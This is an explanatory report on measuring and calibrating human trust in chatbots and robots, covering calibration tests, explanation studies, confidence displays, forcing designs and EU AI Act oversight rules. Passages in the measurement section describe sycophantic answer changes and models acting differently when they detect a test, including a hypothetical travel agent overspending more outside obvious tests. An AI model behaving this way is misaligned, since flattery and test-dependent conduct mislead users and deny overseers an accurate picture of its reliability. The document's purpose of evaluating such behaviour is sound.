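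The tester should also compare the chatbot's stated confidence with how often it is right. Suppose it gives 200 answers with a stated confidence of 90%, and 150 of them (75%) are right. The chatbot overstates its accuracy by 15 percentage points, and a user who relied on the stated figure would expect 20 wrong answers but get 50. A chatbot that was right 90% of the time would almost never get as few as 150 out of 200 by chance.

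The same chatbot may do better at other levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 15 points |
| 70% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 5 points |
| 50% | 100 | 55 | 55% | −5 points |

To summarise the table in one number, a tester can average the gaps, ignoring the minus sign and weighting each by its number of answers:

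Average gap = (200 × 15 + 200 × 5 + 100 × 5) ÷ 500 = 9 points

A small gap between confidence and accuracy isn't enough to make a chatbot useful. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time and labels every answer "70% confident" has a gap of zero, but its users can't tell which answers to check. The best chatbot would often be right and would give lower confidence to its wrong answers.

A third measurement is whether the chatbot gives the same answer whatever the user wants to hear. The tester takes 80 factual questions that the chatbot has answered correctly and asks each one again, adding that she hopes the answer is something else. Suppose 21 of the answers are now wrong. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so she also needs to repeat the 80 questions without the hint. If three answers are wrong without it, the hint probably accounts for about 18 of the 21.

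The hint has to express a wish and contain no evidence, because the chatbot should change its answer if a doctor says she has felt a lump, but not if she says she hopes the patient is healthy. User ratings would be a particularly bad substitute for this measurement, because people may rate a chatbot higher if it tells them what they hoped to hear.

The last measurement is whether the chatbot behaves the same when it seems to be under test as when it doesn't. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A tester can write each task in two versions, one that is obviously a test and one that looks like an ordinary request. Suppose an AI agent that books travel exceeds the customer's budget in 2% of the obvious tests and 9% of the realistic ones. The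 2% would then be a poor guide to how often the agent will overspend for real customers.

If the two rates are the same, the agent may behave consistently, or it may have recognised both versions as tests. Comparing the results with a sample of real bookings would help show which is true.

### What developers promise about trust and dependence

Some developers publish documents describing how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude (January 2026), Anthropic writes that the model should not flatter users or try to increase their reliance on it. Anthropic accepts reliance that users would endorse on reflection, such as having Claude write code that they can't write themselves. It also says that depending on a source one can't check is appropriate if the source is reliable and the trust is sensitive to that reliability, which is close to the definition of warranted trust.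 Anthropic also wants Claude to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing or observing it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* says that the company's models should not be sycophantic, that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and that the models should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

These documents set the right aims, but a company can publish an aim without achieving it. They are mainly useful to an assessor because they give her something definite to check. The measurements above cover flattery and conduct under test. To test for dependence, she could repeatedly tell the chatbot that she plans to ask a pharmacist about its answer, and count how often it discourages her. She could also repeatedly ask it to make a personal decision for her, and record whether it helps her think or simply decides. Neither test would require her to say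 how attached she feels to the chatbot.

### Whether the choice of criteria makes trustworthiness subjective

People choose the criteria, and *Keep Trusting* notes that there is still no consensus on what makes an AI system trustworthy. NIST says that people should use their judgement to select the metrics and the threshold for each. Its framework may also change because of a White House instruction, and a system could then do better or worse against the framework's criteria even though neither the system nor its users had changed. One might conclude that trustworthiness is a matter of opinion, and that the opinions that matter are those of officials rather than users.

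But the choice of standard doesn't change how well a system performs. If NIST dropped fairness from its list, the melanoma system would be as inaccurate on dark skin as before, and patients with dark skin would still have reason to care about the inaccuracy.

The objection is stronger when a maker chooses its own criteria, because it can choose ones its product already meets. Duenser and Douglas describe a related complaint by the philosopher Reinhardt that "trust" has become an umbrella term for an inconclusive list of things people consider good. Stating the criteria on the label helps, but the assessor should also set them before the test and justify them by what the system is for and whom it could harm.

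### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

A more serious objection is that a system may do well in tests and badly in use. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. They also describe the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", meaning that a system may answer expert-level science questions but miscount the objects in a picture. Testers therefore have to include easy tasks, even though success at hard tasks is usually good evidence that a person can do easy ones.

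Testers can also miss failures because they look only for successes. Stanton and Jensen describe a task in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to work out the rule behind them. Most guess "add two" and try only sequences that fit that guess, so they never discover that any three increasing numbers follow the rule. People in a distrustful frame of mind were more likely to try sequences that didn't fit their guess. Someone testing a chatbot should look for the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

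If a chatbot passes 300 tests without one dangerous answer, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence). With a million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 dangerous answers a day. The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real conversations, which they rarely are.

These are reasons to be cautious about test results, but not to replace them with users' feelings. Those are a worse guide, because users have also seen only some of the system's behaviour and often can't tell which answers were wrong. Users can still contribute evidence by reporting specific errors that someone can check, such as "It told me the bridge was open, and it was closed", rather than general feelings such as "I don't trust it any more". An assessor shouldn't simply count complaints, because annoyed users complain more. She should check a random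 sample of real conversations, including those nobody complained about.

ISO defines reliability as performing as required "for a given time interval, under given conditions". A chatbot's maker may change the model at any time, so a test result from March applies to the version people were using in March. After an update, someone needs to run the tests again before anyone can say the new version deserves the same trust.

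## What brings trust closer to what a system deserves

Published error rates can show how much trust a chatbot deserves in general, but its users still have to decide whether to accept each answer. Designers, employers and lawmakers have tried to help them with explanations, confidence scores, enforced delays, training and legal duties.

Raising or lowering trust is easy, but calibrating it is harder because people have to treat good and bad advice differently. A friendlier voice makes a navigation device more persuasive whether its route is good or bad, and a warning label makes it less persuasive in both cases. A remedy for over-reliance works only if it makes people follow bad advice less often without making them follow good advice less often.

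A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that a remedy meets this standard. For yes-or-no decisions:

Accuracy = (share of advice that is right × share of right advice followed) + (share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice rejected)

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, with an explanation for each conclusion. The first group judged 61.8% of the prices correctly and the second 66.9%. But the second group followed more of both the right advice (77.4% compared with 67.8%) and the wrong advice (64.6% compared with 56.2%). Its accuracy was higher largely because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. If the AI had been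 right 40% of the time, the same increases would have lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

When the conclusions from the photographs and the specifications matched, showing them made participants more likely to follow the AI's advice. When the conclusions conflicted, showing them made no detectable difference. Participants seem to have taken a match as a sign that the advice was right, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether the conclusions matched or not.

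### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help people check

Designers hope that an explanation will let users notice bad reasoning. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with AI advisers that were about as accurate as the people they advised. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%.

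That small overall difference combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews. Participants found out after each review whether they had been right, so they may also have learned to rely on the AI less.

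Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. They tested this by having people solve mazes with a simulated AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting chatbot users from manipulation, summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task.

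The earlier calculation shows why the effort of checking matters. If a check takes a minute and saves 0.48 minutes (about 29 seconds) on average, people are right to skip it. If an explanation shortens the check to 15 seconds, checking becomes worthwhile. But an explanation that takes two minutes to read and doesn't help the reader spot errors only gives her more reasons to agree with the system.

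Language models can produce fluent reasons for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation on difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose participants who had studied these subjects at school but would struggle to solve the problems themselves. Each of the five groups had 25 people, who judged four right answers and four wrong ones. Some saw the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates before its answer:

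| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. Summaries, like two-sided arguments, raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers was lowest with two-sided arguments, but each group judged only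 about 100 wrong answers, so the 7.3-point drop could easily be chance.

Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful in 83.0% of cases and the two-sided argument in 72.4%, although the one-sided argument led them to accept more wrong answers than any other explanation did.

Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who could not check the answers. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made checking easy. They showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on claims such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Two documents with the evidence were one click away on the same screen. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. They used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, a difference of almost 38 points. Neither figure changed detectably with the type of explanation, or when there was no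 real explanation at all. (The study is also a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so the correlation between questionnaire scores and reliance reported earlier comes from the same participants.)

About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, where people had to follow links to outside websites, only 10% to 28% clicked. Participants seem to have partly relied on explanations in place of the evidence: those without an explanation opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations.

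This experiment can't show how much the evidence contributed, because every participant had it. Participants also lost nothing by choosing to do more research, whereas a journalist with a deadline would lose time. But the result fits research reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, in which cited sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. They suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete.

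### Stating how uncertain the system is

A confidence score can help people decide which answers to check if the system is right more often when its score is high. But people rely more on answers with high scores even when those answers are no more accurate. Warren and colleagues balanced the claims in their experiment so that high certainty was as common among wrong verdicts as among right ones. Participants still used 62.6% of the verdicts with a stated certainty above 50%, compared with 46.5% of those below it. They had no way to know about the balancing, so it was reasonable to give weight to the score. People are therefore likely to act on inflated scores if a maker displays them.

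Even when confidence scores are well calibrated, users can't tell from them which of the answers labelled "70% confident" are wrong. This is why, in a study cited by Palod and colleagues, confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the system's accuracy but did not make their decisions more accurate. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, 27% of the people who mentioned using the AI's confidence described a cut-off, such as accepting any answer above 85%. This is sensible if the scores are well calibrated, but it doesn't protect users from mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

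*U-Lens* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in long chatbot answers, notes that systems can express uncertainty in numbers, graphics or words. The wording may matter. A Microsoft review of about 50 papers (2024) reports that first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but...", help reduce over-reliance. An impersonal phrase such as "it is not clear" is more ambiguous, because a patient may think that medical science hasn't settled the question when only the chatbot is unsure.

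Hedging can also increase trust, perhaps because a little doubt makes a source seem more careful than it is. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study in which people trusted a model more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty. The paper also notes that people prefer answers that sound certain, so developers may encourage overconfidence when they train models on people's preferences.

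One way to avoid these problems is to match the tone of an answer to the model's estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which explanations adjusted in this way narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. This gives users a reason to treat some answers differently from others, unlike adding "I'm not sure" to every answer.

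### Answering before seeing the advice

People who see advice straight away may never form their own view to compare it with. Designers can prevent this with a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think at the moment of decision. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient three times out of four.

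Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise, or wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The researchers found no significant differences among these three forcing designs and combined their results, which therefore aren't evidence for answering first in particular:

| | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs | No AI |
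|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | No advice to follow |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing people to think first clearly reduced over-reliance, although they still did much worse than people with no AI on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that when it was right, people who saw its suggestion immediately were right about 72% of the time, and people in the forcing designs about 67%. These are rough estimates from adjusted averages, but they suggest that forcing also made people follow good advice less often, which nearly cancelled the gain.

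Forcing has other drawbacks. On a five-point scale, participants rated the complexity of the forcing designs 2.95 and that of the others 2.64. A 30-second wait would add 50 minutes to the day of a doctor who looks at 100 photographs. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its design by customer satisfaction could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

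The benefit may also differ between people. Among those who enjoy demanding thinking, the share who followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance. The first group also liked the forcing designs less than the immediate suggestion.

Later tests had mixed results. According to *AI Watchdog*, in one-off decisions forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three forcing methods failed in a study where 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, especially among those who least enjoyed demanding thinking. Palod and colleagues cite a test in which several measures reduced over-reliance on language models but did not improve appropriate reliance. People who answer first may also cling to their answer, as the ChatBench participants seem to have done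 when they gave the AI too little weight.

Answering before seeing the system's advice therefore seems best suited to rare, serious decisions by people who know enough to form a useful first opinion, such as a specialist reviewing a possible cancer. It seems less useful for someone asking a chatbot for the capital of Mongolia.

### Teaching people where a system fails

The warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" applies to every answer, so it gives users no reason to check one rather than another. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which this warning did not change how medical students used the chatbot's diagnostic advice. In another experiment, an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements.

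Telling people where a system tends to fail seems to work better. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues (also reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues), descriptions of a system's typical failures helped people find errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task.

Knowing where a system tends to fail could help a doctor decide what to check. Suppose she uses the melanoma system that is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin, and she has 100 photographs of each but time to check only half of the total. The system will get five of the light-skin photographs and 20 of the dark-skin ones wrong. If a general warning leads her to check at random, and her checks catch every error, she will find about 12 or 13 of the 25 errors. If she knows about the difference in accuracy and checks the dark-skin photographs, she will find 20 in the same amount of time and can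 accept the mostly good advice on light skin without delay.

Before this kind of training can begin, someone has to find the failures and describe them in terms users understand. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that few people know what a score of 85% on a technical benchmark means for them, and proposes simpler reports of how a model is likely to behave. A chatbot's failures are harder to describe than a classifier's, because they may follow no obvious pattern and may change after an update.

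Timing also matters. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnoses more than lessons about bias did. A doctor may forget a training session from months ago, but she is less likely to overlook a warning beside the photograph that the system misses more melanomas on skin like her patient's.

### Holding people accountable

In the simulated cockpit, students who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors. That correlation doesn't show that giving the responsibility back would reduce errors, but Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether it would in a further experiment, published in 2000. Participants made fewer errors of omission and commission when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

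Both kinds of error occur only when the aid fails, so error rates don't measure how accountability affects people's use of good advice. A doctor who expects blame for every missed melanoma may refer every patient with a mole. She will then follow the system less often when it clears a mole, whether or not it is right.

Blanchard and colleagues report that courts have held lawyers accountable for AI-invented citations, treating them as a failure of professional checking rather than an excusable fault in the tool. This seems fair because a lawyer can look up a citation quickly and knows that she should. Accountability can make people use the checks they have, but it doesn't help people who lack the time or evidence to check.

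### Robots that discourage over-trust

People using an evacuation robot have even less time. Penn State's *CAREER* project, which the US National Science Foundation supports with $500,000 from June 2021 to May 2027, aims to develop robots that prevent over-trust during emergencies. The researchers want to find out which situations and recent experiences lead people to trust a robot too much. They also plan to develop ways for robots to detect over-trust from people's behavior, and to design commands and explanations that correct it.

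Suppose a robot is leading someone towards an exit using an outdated map. A useful robot might stop, say that it is lost and point to the nearest exit sign. To do that, it has to detect both its own failure and the person's trust. Detecting its own failure can be hard, because a robot circling the wrong room may have no indication that the room is wrong.

The project also plans behaviours that let a robot "assert authority". These could save people who would otherwise ignore good directions, but they could also make people more likely to follow a robot towards a blocked door. In the simulated office, people followed a robot that displayed a false claim about the nearer exit, so a robot's explanations can restore trust that it doesn't deserve. Tests of these robots will need to include trials in which the robot is wrong. The evacuation studies so far show how readily people follow a robot,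 but not whether a robot can get them to stop.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Under Article 14, developers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

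An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in areas the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The obvious criticism of the provision on automation bias is that people can be aware of a bias and still act on it. The pilots who shut down a working engine knew how to confirm a fire, and the clinicians reading chest X-rays had heard that their system was unreliable, but both groups followed wrong advice. If a developer can satisfy the provision by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual, the provision will probably achieve as little as the warning to the medical students did.

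Defenders of Article 14 can reply that awareness is only one of its requirements, and that overseers can't use their power to override a system if they don't know they may need to. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, the Article also requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Separate confirmation is important because pairs of students in one of Skitka's experiments made about as many errors as students working alone.

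The requirement would mean more if developers had to show its effect on behaviour. A developer could test overseers before and after training on cases with known answers, and publish how often they follow the system when it is right and when it is wrong. If the share of wrong advice they followed fell from 60% to 30%, while the share of right advice they followed only fell from 95% to 94%, that would be good evidence that the training works. A signed form saying that they know about automation bias wouldn't show whether the training had changed their behaviour.

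### Whether users should have to be vigilant at all

Many of these remedies require users to make up for faults they didn't cause. One can object that developers should make systems trustworthy instead. If a million users each spend a minute checking for an error, they spend almost 17,000 hours on a problem that a developer can fix once for everybody.

In the meal experiment, the AI was wrong about the main ingredient on 25 of every 100 questions. People who saw its suggestion immediately followed it on 64% of those, so they copied 16 errors. The forcing designs would reduce that to 12. Halving the AI's error rate would reduce it to eight if people kept following its errors at the same rate, and it would not make them wait or lose good advice.

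Blanchard and colleagues describe ways to reduce errors before an answer reaches the user, such as having a chatbot draw on a verified collection of documents or having a person review some of its answers. But they argue that users' behaviour would still matter even if systems improved. A more accurate model might not help people who fail to benefit from a capable one, like those in the medical study by Bean and colleagues. Its errors would also be rarer and harder to stay alert for, as Bainbridge warned.

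This reply shows that users need some way to catch errors, but not that they should bear most of the burden. Developers control much of what helps users do this, including accurate confidence scores, evidence on the same screen and a clear account of where the system fails. The family doctor can reasonably take ten seconds to compare a mole with confirmed cases that the system displays beside it. If the developer only warns her that the system can make mistakes, she is still responsible for catching them but has no practical way to do so.
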